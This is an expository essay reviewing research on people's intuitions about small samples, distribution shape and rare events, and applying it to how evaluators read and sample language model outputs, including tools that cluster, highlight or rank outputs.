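In 1971, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the answers of 84 psychologists to a question about an imaginary study. The study had tested 20 people and found a result that was just statistically significant ($z = 2.23$). The psychologists estimated the probability that ten more people, analysed separately, would also give a significant result. Their median answer was 85%, but a reasonable answer is about 48%. If the true effect is as large as the one first observed, halving the sample reduces the expected $z$ to $2.23/\sqrt{2}$, or 1.58, slightly below the 1.645 needed for significance in a one-sided test. Only nine of the psychologists answered between 40% and 60%.

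Tversky and Kahneman called this error belief in the *law of small numbers*. The name plays on the law of large numbers, by which large samples tend to resemble their source. People expect the same of small samples. An evaluator who saw one failure in ten outputs might expect about one in the next ten, but the next ten could easily contain none even if the failure rate is 10%.

Those psychologists had no financial reason to answer carefully. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, paid people for accurate answers about simulated coin flips, though the incentives were weak. The first of their two experiments used 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh. Across both experiments, people put the chance of heads on a first flip at 44% to 50% on average, but at only 32% to 37% after nine heads in a row. This is the gambler's fallacy, and it follows from the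 law of small numbers, because people who expect a short run to be balanced will think tails is due. But fewer than half of the participants seemed to believe it, so the averages partly reflect large errors by a minority.

By contrast, people trusted large samples too little. The table shows what they expected from 1,000 flips of a fair coin.

| Number of heads | True probability | Average belief |
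|---|---|---|
| 0–487 | 21.5% | 26% |
| 488–496 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 497–503 | 18% | 21% |
| 504–512 | 20% | 13.5% |
| 513–1,000 | 21.5% | 27% |

Participants overestimated the chance of results far from 500 and of results almost exactly at 500. Someone with these beliefs might trust a test of ten outputs too much and dismiss a test of 1,000 as luck.

The wording of the question also changed the answers. The true probability of exactly five heads in ten flips is 24.6%. Participants in the first experiment gave it 20% on average when they had to assign a probability to each of the 11 possible counts, and 39% when the only categories were five heads and anything else. In the second experiment the figures were 28% and 34%. People tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see. A review form with five boxes for kinds of harm and one for "harmless" would therefore probably produce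 higher estimates of harm than a form with only "harmful" and "harmless". Once Benjamin and colleagues allowed for this effect, participants' beliefs about samples of ten flips were reasonably accurate.

The same people could be accurate on one question about the flips and wrong on another. Their answers about streaks implied that nine heads in ten flips was at least 20 times as common as ten heads, but their direct estimates of the two counts implied a ratio of about ten, which is correct.

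In all of these questions, participants knew the coin was fair and had to predict the sample, whereas an evaluator has to infer the rate from the sample. Too much faith in small samples would cause mistakes in both tasks, but these coin-flip questions test only prediction.

### Judging from a few remembered cases

One explanation for this mixture of skill and error is the *naive sampling model*, according to which people store individual cases in memory without summarising them. To make a judgement, they recall about four cases, roughly as many as short-term memory can hold, and assume that the whole distribution looks like those four.

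This works fairly well for some questions. The mean of a small random sample is right on average, and so is the proportion of failures in it, but the spread is too small. The mean squared distance of $n$ cases from their own mean has an expected value of $(n-1)/n$ times the true variance, so four remembered cases give only three-quarters of the true variance on average.

The shape of a distribution is even harder to judge. Suppose half of a model's outputs score 0 and the other half score 100, so that every output is 50 points from the true mean. If someone remembers four outputs, they will split evenly only three times in eight. Half the time they will split three to one. Their mean will then be 25 or 75, and three of the four will be only 25 points from it. One time in eight, all four will be identical. On average, half of the remembered outputs lie within 25 points of the remembered mean,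 so the scores seem to cluster around a central value even though no output has that score.

Lindskog, Winman and Juslin, in *Naïve Point Estimation*, call this an illusion of unimodality. They suggest that a small sample is unlikely to include both modes, but when the modes are equal, a sample of four includes both seven times in eight. Most of the illusion in this example comes from the shifting mean, and it would fool only someone who judges shape by distance from the mean. A person who recalled two scores of 0 and two of 100 might notice two groups. Missing a mode matters more when that mode is smaller. If 10% of outputs belong to the second mode, four randomly recalled outputs include none of them 66% of the time.

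To test the model, Lindskog and colleagues had 30 students learn the revenues of 60 invented companies, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, by guessing each one and then seeing the correct figure. Half of the students saw revenues mostly near the middle of the scale, and the other half saw revenues mostly near the two ends. The students then guessed the revenues of 60 new companies from the same distribution. Finally, they estimated how many of the original companies fell into each tenth of the scale.

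In the two-peaked group, 87% of the students gave final estimates with two peaks, so most of them knew the shape. But only 7% made two-peaked guesses for the new companies. Many students guessed values that, by their own estimates, hardly ever occurred.

The contrast is weaker than those percentages suggest, because only 27% of the guesses for new companies fell in the middle two tenths of the scale. An even spread would have put 20% there. Another cluster fell in the lowest tenth, apparently because students assumed that a company they didn't recognise must be small.

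A guess near the mean can also be sensible, since it avoids very large errors. A later experiment therefore offered half of its 40 students a bonus for each guess within 100 of the true revenue. Under that rule, a guess of 100 would earn the bonus about 34% of the time and a guess of 500 only about 10%. The bonus made no significant difference. In another experiment, all 48 students could earn the same kind of bonus, and guesses in the middle became more common as training went on.

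Sorting the revenues into categories helped more. Some of the 40 students had learned the revenues by choosing one of five labels, from "small" to "large", instead of guessing a number. These students later placed 15% of their guesses in the middle fifth of the scale, compared with 24% for the others. The difference is modest and the experiment was small, but it suggests that evaluators may judge the shape of a distribution better if they sort outputs into categories as they read.

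Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), in *Calculate or wait*, found further evidence that the way of asking matters. In each of two experiments, 48 students learned 60 revenues and then described the distribution in two ways. They estimated how many revenues fell into each tenth of the scale, and they picked the matching graph from a set of eleven. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the estimates scored 0.71 in the first experiment and 0.72 in the second, while the choice of graph scored 0.31 and 0.30. (The gap depends partly on how one defines chance. Under one alternative definition, the difference in the second experiment was no longer significant.)

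When the distribution of revenues had two peaks, 75% of the students in the first experiment and 62% in the second picked a graph with two peaks. Five of the eleven graphs in the first experiment had two peaks, so students choosing at random would have picked one of them 45% of the time. Students chose more accurately if they had estimated the counts first. Knowing that they would be asked about shape also helped somewhat.

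It is therefore probably better for an evaluator to ask a reader "How many of these outputs were refusals?" than "Did the model seem to have two ways of answering?" This assumes the reader can already tell what counts as a refusal. The students had numbers and a ready-made scale, but a reader of free text has to invent the categories.

### Do people expect one peak?

People might also miss a second mode because they expect most things to cluster around an average. Nisbett and Kunda (1985), in *Perception of Social Distributions*, looked for this expectation by asking some University of Michigan students how often they did things like play tennis or go to parties, or how much they liked things like *Star Wars* or McDonald's hamburgers. Other students estimated how 100 fellow students would answer.

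When the true answers had two peaks, 34% of the students' estimates also had two, and 51% had a single peak near the centre. When the true answers had one central peak, 64% of the estimates matched it and 20% had two peaks. So the students had some sense of when opinion was divided, but even then they gave a single central peak more often than two peaks.

In a second study, students' estimates of a distribution's shape depended partly on their own position in it. Students near the middle of a scale were more likely to draw a distribution with a central peak. When a student's own answer fitted the true shape, the student estimated that shape 60% of the time. When it didn't fit, students wrongly gave the shape that matched their own answer 28% of the time.

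Nisbett and Kunda nevertheless considered the students' overall accuracy impressive. On a ten-point scale, the typical estimate of an average attitude was off by only 0.89 points, and the students' pooled estimates closely matched most of the true distributions. But an individual's estimate of an average was only about as accurate as polling two to four random students, and an estimate of spread was about as accurate as polling six to eleven.

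Those students were drawing on years of scattered experience, so their errors may have come from the people they happened to know. Human judgement looks better in experiments that control what people see. In one, 619 people recruited online saw 100 numbers between 1 and 10, one at a time for 0.6 seconds each. Some then predicted the next 100 numbers by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns to form a histogram. Others answered direct questions about the same prediction, such as what the 90th number would be if the 100 were sorted from lowest to highest.

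People who drew a histogram were off by 0.94 on average, compared with 2.09 for people who answered the questions directly. Ranges that should have contained 80% of the numbers contained about 82% when researchers read them off the histograms, but only 48% to 65% when people stated them directly. Much of what looks like poor statistical intuition may therefore come from how people have to express it. However, the experiment used only distributions that were flat or had a single peak, so it could not show whether people would notice a second peak.

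Yeung and Whalen (2015), in *Learning of bimodally distributed quantities*, used a similar task with two peaks. They showed 200 people 48 numbers between 1 and 10, for one second each, and asked how often they would expect each number among the next 100. They varied the distance between the peaks from zero to eight. People learned all the distributions about equally well, and the further apart the peaks were, the more strongly two-peaked their answers were. With the widest gap, the bimodality coefficient (described in the section on two-mode behaviour) was 0.81 for the numbers shown and 0.71 for the average answer.

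In a second experiment, 163 people saw 12, 24, 48 or 96 numbers in similar two-peaked proportions. Their answers were about equally accurate and equally two-peaked whatever the sample size. Yeung and Whalen take this as a sign of how quickly people learn, but acknowledge that it also resembles the law of small numbers. In the sample of 12, the values 3, 4, 7 and 8 each appeared twice, while 5 and 6 each appeared once, so each value in a peak had only one more case than the values between the peaks. Such a sample is only about twice as probable from a source with two peaks in those proportions as from one in which the values from 2 to 9 are equally common. For the sample of 96, the ratio is about 230. People reproduced what they had seen very well, but they should have been far less sure of the second peak after 12 numbers than after 96.

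When Yeung and Whalen replaced the numbers with black circles of ten sizes, accuracy fell at every distance between the peaks, and people's answers became less clearly two-peaked. People who saw more circles reproduced the distribution more accurately, but their answers were no more two-peaked.

The circles are probably the closest to text of all the materials in these experiments. A circle's size is harder to recognise and remember than a number such as 7, because people have to judge it by eye and similar sizes are easy to confuse in memory. It seems at least as hard to judge how evasive or flattering an answer is. A reader who rates such qualities as she goes is therefore more likely to miss a second mode than one who counts the answers with a definite feature, such as a dose.

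Some experiments have found the opposite bias, towards seeing two peaks that aren't there. Nie, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Illusory bimodality in repeated reconstructions of probability distributions*, had 48 students at Peking University watch meteors fall on 20 possible spots on a planet. After every 60 meteors, the students set the heights of 20 bars to show how likely each spot was. They earned more the closer their bars came to the true distribution.

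When every spot was equally likely, the students' bars still tended to form two humps. The tendency lasted through 30 rounds, by which time they had watched up to 1,800 meteors. It also appeared in the 16 students who started with the flat distribution and so couldn't have carried over a two-peaked pattern from an earlier planet.

Nie and colleagues measured the humps by splitting each set of bars into waves with one cycle, two cycles and so on, and comparing their strength with that in randomly shuffled bars. Shuffling is a weak comparison because any smooth curve has stronger slow waves than shuffled bars do. But in the half of the experiment where the true distribution stayed fixed, the two-cycle wave was stronger than chance and the one-cycle wave wasn't, which smooth drawing alone doesn't easily explain. The method also detected humps that averaging across students would have hidden,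 because different students put them in different places.

So people don't always expect one peak. Nisbett and Kunda's students leaned towards one peak, Yeung and Whalen's participants mostly reproduced what they saw, and the students in Peking added a second peak. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a reader's bias by assuming its direction. If several people have read the same outputs, it is also worth looking at each impression separately before averaging them.

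### Rare outcomes, described and experienced

Someone who reads that a model fails 10% of the time may treat it differently from someone who has used it for an afternoon. Hertwig and colleagues (2004) studied this difference with gambles. They gave 50 students written descriptions of pairs of options, such as a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Another 50 students saw only two buttons, and pressing a button produced an outcome from one of the options. These students could press the buttons as often as they liked before making one real choice.

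Of the students who read the description, 64% chose the certain small loss over the gamble, compared with 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. This difference is called the *description-experience gap*. People act as if rare outcomes matter less when they have to discover them than when they read about them.

Small samples explain much of the gap. The median student pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per option. In seven draws, an outcome with a probability of 10% has a 48% chance of not appearing. Many students therefore never saw the large loss, so to them the gamble appeared to lose nothing.

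Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error caused the whole gap. Wulff and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained when the experienced frequencies matched the described ones. The size of the gap also depended on the options, and signs of a real difference in how people weigh probabilities appeared mainly when one option was safe and the other risky.

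Choices between gambles don't show how likely people think a loss is, because someone can know that a loss happens one time in ten and still decide to risk it. But the part of the gap that comes from small samples should also apply when people read a model's outputs, because it depends only on which cases they have seen. A manager who tries a model 20 times and sees no failures can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 10%. Giving her the measured rate along with the examples would at least tell her about the cases she didn't see.

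### Overlooking rare targets

A reader can also overlook a failure that is in the sample. People searching for a target miss it more often when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see when they were rare.

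If someone reading outputs had the same 30% miss rate, they would report about seven of ten failures among 1,000 outputs. If they reported no failures in 1,000 outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.43%, instead of the 0.3% that would apply if they caught every failure.

Researchers have disagreed about why people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people who had pressed "no target" hundreds of times were often just pressing it too quickly. When they let people correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. The same year, Wolfe and colleagues used a harder search and found that many misses remained even when people could correct them. They concluded that people mainly become less willing to say that a target is present. Both explanations could be right, with hasty answers mattering more in easy searches.

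The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

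None of these experiments involved reading text. Reading an output takes longer than searching an image, and a failure may be spread over several paragraphs. But a reader who has just passed 500 harmless answers has the same reasons to speed up and to judge a doubtful answer harmless. An evaluator could estimate how many failures the reader misses by planting known ones among the outputs. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people stay alert when targets became rare again, so planted failures might also help readers catch real ones.

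### What readers see in a chart

Readers of a chart don't have to rely on memory, but they can still misunderstand what it shows. Researchers often use a bar's height to show an average, with individual scores lying both above and below the top of the bar. But Newman and Scholl (2012) found that people judged a value inside the bar, just below the average, as more likely to belong to the data than a value equally far above the average.

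Kerns and Wilmer (2021) asked people to draw the individual scores they thought produced the average shown by a bar. About one person in five put the scores inside the bar, as if its top were the maximum instead of the average. People at all levels of education made this mistake. Someone who misread a bar showing a model's average harm score in this way would conclude that no output was worse than the average.

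Plots of the whole distribution can also mislead. Correll and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick out the plot whose data contained a flaw, such as a gap or a cluster of outliers, from a set of otherwise similar plots. Histograms, smooth density curves and dot plots all hid some flaws under settings that an analyst might reasonably choose.

Smoothing has an effect that is easy to calculate. A density curve replaces each score with a small bell curve and adds them up. If the bell curves have standard deviation $h$, the spread of each group in the data grows from $\sigma$ to $\sqrt{\sigma^2+h^2}$ on average. A common default sets $h$ to

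$$h = 1.06\,s\,n^{-1/5}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of all $n$ scores. Take two equally common groups of outputs whose means are three standard deviations apart. With 50 outputs and the default setting, the dip between the peaks shrinks from 36% to about 4% in the average curve, which few readers would notice. With 14 outputs or fewer, the average curve has only one peak.

The default smoothing for a density curve is designed for scores that come from a single bell curve, so it is too heavy when there are two groups. An evaluator can redraw the curve with half the smoothing to see whether a second peak appears, though in a small sample that peak may be due to chance. She can also plot one dot per output beneath the curve, moving dots with the same score slightly apart so that the reader can see how many outputs are behind each peak.

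## What people notice when they read model outputs

People who build things with language models often judge a prompt by reading a few of its outputs. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who use models for open-ended work, such as writing stories or generating artificial data. About six in ten said they often start with automatic measures, but the researchers usually read outputs in a notebook or text file until the outputs seemed good enough. They often took five to ten outputs per prompt to "get a feel" for the range, which one researcher called an "impression test".

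Ten outputs usually show what a prompt tends to produce, but a behaviour with a 5% rate is absent from all ten about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and from a set of five about 77% of the time. The researchers knew that a few outputs could mislead them, and they considered rare outputs especially important for safety and reliability. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand in ChatGPT. The main obstacle was reading the outputs, because the researchers found long blocks of text overwhelming and struggled to see what the outputs shared or lacked.

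They also had no agreed way to say how much a set of texts varies. One researcher asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. She wasn't sure whether to call those stories similar.

### One answer or ten

Beginners often rely on even fewer outputs. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave people with no AI expertise a prototype tool for designing a chatbot, and found that they tried out prompts haphazardly and tended to overgeneralise. According to Reif and colleagues' summary of the study, some stopped testing when the behaviour they wanted appeared once, and others gave up on a promising prompt after one failure.

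This is the law of small numbers, and it makes comparing prompts unreliable. Suppose one prompt works 70% of the time and another works 50% of the time. With one output from each, the better prompt looks better only 35% of the time. The two look equal 50% of the time, and the worse one looks better 15% of the time.

Showing several answers at once might make people more careful. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested this with 19 people, nearly all students. Each person saw one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers to the same question, and another ten with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour. After each display, they filled in questionnaires about trust, mental workload and how human the system seemed.

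The display had no statistically significant effect on any of the three, though the study had too few participants to rule out a real effect. Reif and colleagues cite the study as showing that a single response leads to undue trust, but that was the hypothesis, and only some of the interviews support it. One participant said they would be more inclined to trust a single answer, and that many different ones suggested the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another thought the variety made the model seem knowledgeable.

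Several participants treated agreement between answers as a sign of accuracy. One said that if the main answer stayed the same, there would be no need to check it on Google. But a model can be consistently wrong, so readers still have to check an answer even when ten outputs agree. One of the questions was a riddle in which Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and both have brothers. The solver must work out who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers printed in the paper begin by naming Keira.

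### Reading tens to hundreds of outputs

Some people read far more than ten outputs. For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who develop or study systems based on language models. All of them read outputs themselves. The number ranged from two or three at a time to a thousand, which one start-up founder had printed on paper. Gero and colleagues call the range from tens to hundreds of outputs the *mesoscale*, which is too much text to remember but less than people usually use in a formal labelling project.

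The researchers built a display that puts outputs side by side in a grid. One setting highlights phrases that recur across outputs, another highlights words that are unusual for the set, and a third gives the same colour to sentences with similar wording and position. They compared the display with a plain list in an experiment with 24 students.

The grid made no measurable difference when the task was to choose and edit one of nine versions of an email. It helped more when the students had to describe how 25 answers from GPT-3.5 differed from 25 from GPT-4. They listed more differences with the grid than with the list, and spent longer on the task (9.7 minutes versus 8.8). Students using the list complained that they forgot what they had concluded about one model while scrolling to the other.

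Gero and colleagues counted the differences that students wrote down, some of which may not be real differences between the models. A display that helps people notice patterns will also help them notice accidental ones. For example, if six of the 50 answers mention flashcards and both models are equally likely to mention them, the six will still split five to one or more unevenly about 19% of the time.

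In eight further case studies, people brought their own tasks. A woman designing a prompt for a journalism tool looked at 50 outputs and noticed one failure, which mattered because a bad output would break the web application she was planning. If the true failure rate were 2%, a sample of ten outputs would contain no failures 82% of the time. Even her sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate of the rate, since one failure in 50 has a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.05% to 10.6%.

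### A graph compared with a list

Reif and colleagues merged many outputs into a graph to make them easier to read. Each output starts as a chain of words. The program then merges words from different outputs if they are the same or close in meaning and occur at similar positions. The outputs' paths run together where they all use the same phrase and split where they differ. Words that appear in many outputs are larger and closer to the centre.

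They compared the graph with a scrolling list in three online experiments. Participants acted as game designers working on prompts for descriptions of monsters and places. Everyone used both displays, with different outputs in each.

- **Comparing diversity (47 people).** Participants saw two sets of outputs from one prompt, generated at temperatures 0.1 apart, and chose the more varied set. They answered as many of these questions as they could in three minutes per display. The higher temperature counted as the right answer.
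- **Describing one set (44 people).** Participants saw 20 outputs from one prompt and answered questions such as which name appeared most often, what fraction mentioned a certain creature, and which theme fitted most of the outputs.
- **Comparing two sets (40 people).** Participants saw 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts. They judged which set mentioned a name or phrase more often and which prompt had probably produced a given sentence.

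| Task | People analysed | Accuracy | Time | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing diversity | 36 | Graph ahead by 12 points (95% interval 3 to 21) | Graph 11 seconds faster per question | Strongly for the graph |
| Describing one set | 26 | List ahead by 5.7 points (1.5 to 9.8) | Graph 1 minute slower | Split between strong views on each side |
| Comparing two sets | 40 | List ahead by 10 points (4 to 16) | Graph 58 seconds slower | Spread across the scale |

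None of the time differences was statistically significant, though the first came close ($p = 0.052$). The accuracy results leave out people who hadn't completed both displays, including 18 of the 44 in the second experiment. Some of them had run out of time, and if this happened mostly with one display, the results make that display look better than it is. In the first experiment, a set generated at the higher temperature can by chance be the less varied one, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

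Participants' comments suggest why each display suited different tasks. In the graph, readers can see how diverse the whole set of outputs is from how much the paths branch, while with a list they have to remember earlier outputs as they read later ones. Questions about names, phrases and percentages depend on the exact text, which a list keeps intact. To read that text in the graph, readers have to follow a path through a dense drawing, which some participants found hard.

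After all three tasks, participants favoured the graph over the list for understanding the range of outputs, although they had been more accurate with the list in two of them. Readers' sense that they understand the distribution is therefore weak evidence that they do. About 80% of the comments on combining the displays were positive, but the experiments didn't test a combined display.

### One odd output among many

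The output that matters most to a safety evaluator may appear only once in the sample. Suppose 19 outputs to a patient read "You should not take these together" and one reads "You should take these together". The dangerous output shares almost all its words with the others, so the graph shows the difference only as a thin line that skips "not". A list shows the sentence in full, but a reader who isn't paying attention may miss it.

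An output on a completely different subject would be easier to spot in the graph, as a separate path near the edge. But the tool has a slider that fades words found in few outputs, and someone using it to tidy the graph could fade that output. Reif and colleagues acknowledge that adding more outputs can also tangle the graph.

The experiments didn't test whether people notice a single odd output. In the closest question, participants saw a few texts, which mixed real outputs with planted lines about something else, and had to pick the one that the prompt could never have produced. This tests whether they know what the prompt normally produces, but not whether they would find a strange output without being told to look for one. The paper gives no separate result for this question.

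Gero and colleagues likewise note that they tested few tasks about finding outliers. The parts of their work closest to safety auditing are interviews with two artist-researchers who studied chatbots' attitudes to queer identities, and a case study of how models treat identity markers, with up to 39 outputs on screen. These auditors looked for patterns in how a model treats people. The tendency to miss rare targets is more dangerous when someone is searching thousands of refusals for one set of weapon instructions.

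### Tools that choose what to read

When there are too many outputs to read, software can flag some of them. What the reader notices then depends partly on what the software was built to find.

*Token-pattern comparison* finds words that are more common in one set of outputs than in another. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, Spotlight. If "he" and "him" appear much more often after a change to the prompt, Spotlight lists them as a pattern, and the reader checks the outputs that contain them. In the paper's user study, such patterns helped people understand how two sets differed.

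They also tested several ways of finding the patterns on texts with known differences. In one test, half of the stories in one set had male doctors, compared with 80% in the other. Two data-mining methods missed the difference with ten stories per set and found it with 50. Simple word counting found it with ten, but reporting any gendered pronoun counted as success, and false patterns carried no penalty. On emails that differed in formality, the best method scored 0.37 on a scale where 1 means finding every pattern with no false ones, and the others scored 0.

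A method like this is designed to ignore single odd outputs, because it has to separate systematic differences from random variation. If a phrase never appears in one set of 200 outputs, it has to appear in at least six of the 200 outputs in the other set to count as a difference under an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level. The threshold is higher if the method checks thousands of phrases. It would therefore miss a single working recipe for a poison. It also can't detect a behaviour that is equally common in both sets, however harmful it is.

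*Clustering*, mentioned earlier as a way to look for modes in free text, can also show a reader the main kinds of output before she has read them all. One common method, *k-means*, sorts texts into a chosen number of groups so that the total squared distance from each text to its group's centre is as small as possible. This works against small groups. Take a main group of $M$ outputs with standard deviation $s$ along its widest direction, and a smaller group of $m$ outputs at a distance $d$ from it. Giving the small group its own centre reduces the total by

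$$\frac{mM}{m+M}\,d^2$$

whereas splitting a bell-shaped main group down the middle reduces it by about $0.64\,M s^2$. With 990 outputs in the main group and ten in the small one, the reductions are $9.9\,d^2$ and about $630\,s^2$. If the program may form only two groups, it will therefore split the main group and absorb the small one unless the two are at least eight standard deviations apart.

*Evalet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025, not the Kim and colleagues who tested models on school maths problems) uses a more careful method. In its tool, a model picks out the fragments of each output that bear on a criterion, such as harmlessness, and labels what each fragment does. A first round of clustering puts similar labels into small groups and leaves out the outliers. A second round uses k-means to combine the small groups into broad ones. An isolated fragment can still appear as a dot on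 the tool's map, but it belongs to no named group, and a small group may be hidden under a broad group's name.

Reading a few examples from each broad group doesn't solve this. Suppose a group called "medical advice" contains 300 outputs, six of which recommend a lethal dose. Five examples chosen at random will all be harmless 90% of the time. The five closest to the group's centre will probably all be harmless, because outputs near the centre are typical of the group.

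Kim and colleagues tested Evalet on ten people who had worked with language models, using horror stories and advertisements. With the fragments, participants found an average of 3.4 problems with the automatic grader's judgments, compared with 2.3 when they saw only a score and a justification for each whole output. They found fewer problems with the outputs themselves, 2.7 compared with 3.6, but this difference could be due to chance. Some said the fragments made them lose sight of the bigger picture. The researchers also demonstrated Evalet on 200 replies to questions meant to provoke harmful behaviour, where the groups ranged from refusals to recommendations of intimidation. They did not test whether other readers would find the worst replies.

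*Sorting by grader score* is the simplest way to find extreme outputs. Seven of the ten participants used scores to decide what to open, often choosing outputs with 0% or 100%, even when they didn't know why the output got that score. Sorting makes failures hard to find if the grader gives them high scores. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, ordinary ratings from 1 to 5 identified the response that people preferred in 75.5% of pairs, but in only 52.9% of the hardest chat pairs, though some of those errors may be ties. The fragment method did little better on the hard pairs, at 55.9%, and it flagged an answer about popping a balloon as harmful.

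Highlighting can also direct attention within a single output. Berry's LLMbench colours each token that had a probability below about 70% and lists the most likely alternatives. A reader can see where the answer might have gone differently, but has to sample more outputs to find out how it would have continued.

### An order for reading

The evidence supports combining these approaches, since each can miss what another finds. One reasonable order is to read random outputs first, then the extremes, then examples from each cluster, recording how each output was chosen.

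| Step | What it adds | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Read random outputs in full and tally what they contain | An estimate of how common each behaviour is | Partly: a list gave more accurate answers about details in Reif and colleagues' experiments |
| Read the outputs with the highest and lowest scores | Failures too rare for the random sample, if the grader recognises them | Partly: practitioners already do this, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether it finds more failures |
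| Read several outputs from every small cluster, and all those in no cluster | Unusual kinds of output that the scores don't pick out | Partly: clusters of fragments helped people find grader errors, but not more model failures |
| Record the rule that selected each output | A way to keep selected outputs from distorting the rates | No: this follows from sampling theory |

The order is also an inference. Random outputs come first because they show the reader what is normal before she sees the worst cases, and they still give a usable estimate if she runs out of time. About 60 are enough for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in 5% of outputs. If many outputs tie for the lowest score, she should choose among them at random. She should also choose at random within a cluster instead of taking the most typical outputs.

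Reading the lowest-scoring outputs can find far rarer failures than reading a random sample. Suppose 2,000 outputs contain two failures. A random sample of 100 will include at least one only about 10% of the time. If the grader has a 70% chance of ranking each failure among the 20 lowest-scoring outputs, independently of the other, reading those 20 will find at least one failure 91% of the time. But if the failures are fluent falsehoods that the grader rates highly, those 20 will include neither.

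To report a failure rate, she needs the record of which outputs she picked at random. Suppose she finds one failure in 100 random outputs and eight in the 20 with the lowest scores. Pooling them gives nine in 120, or 7.5%, which is far too high because she chose the 20 for their low scores. The random outputs alone give an estimate of 1%. If none of the random outputs was among the 20, she can combine the two results correctly by adding the eight known failures to 1% of the other 1,980 outputs, which makes about 28 failures in 2,000, or 1.4%.
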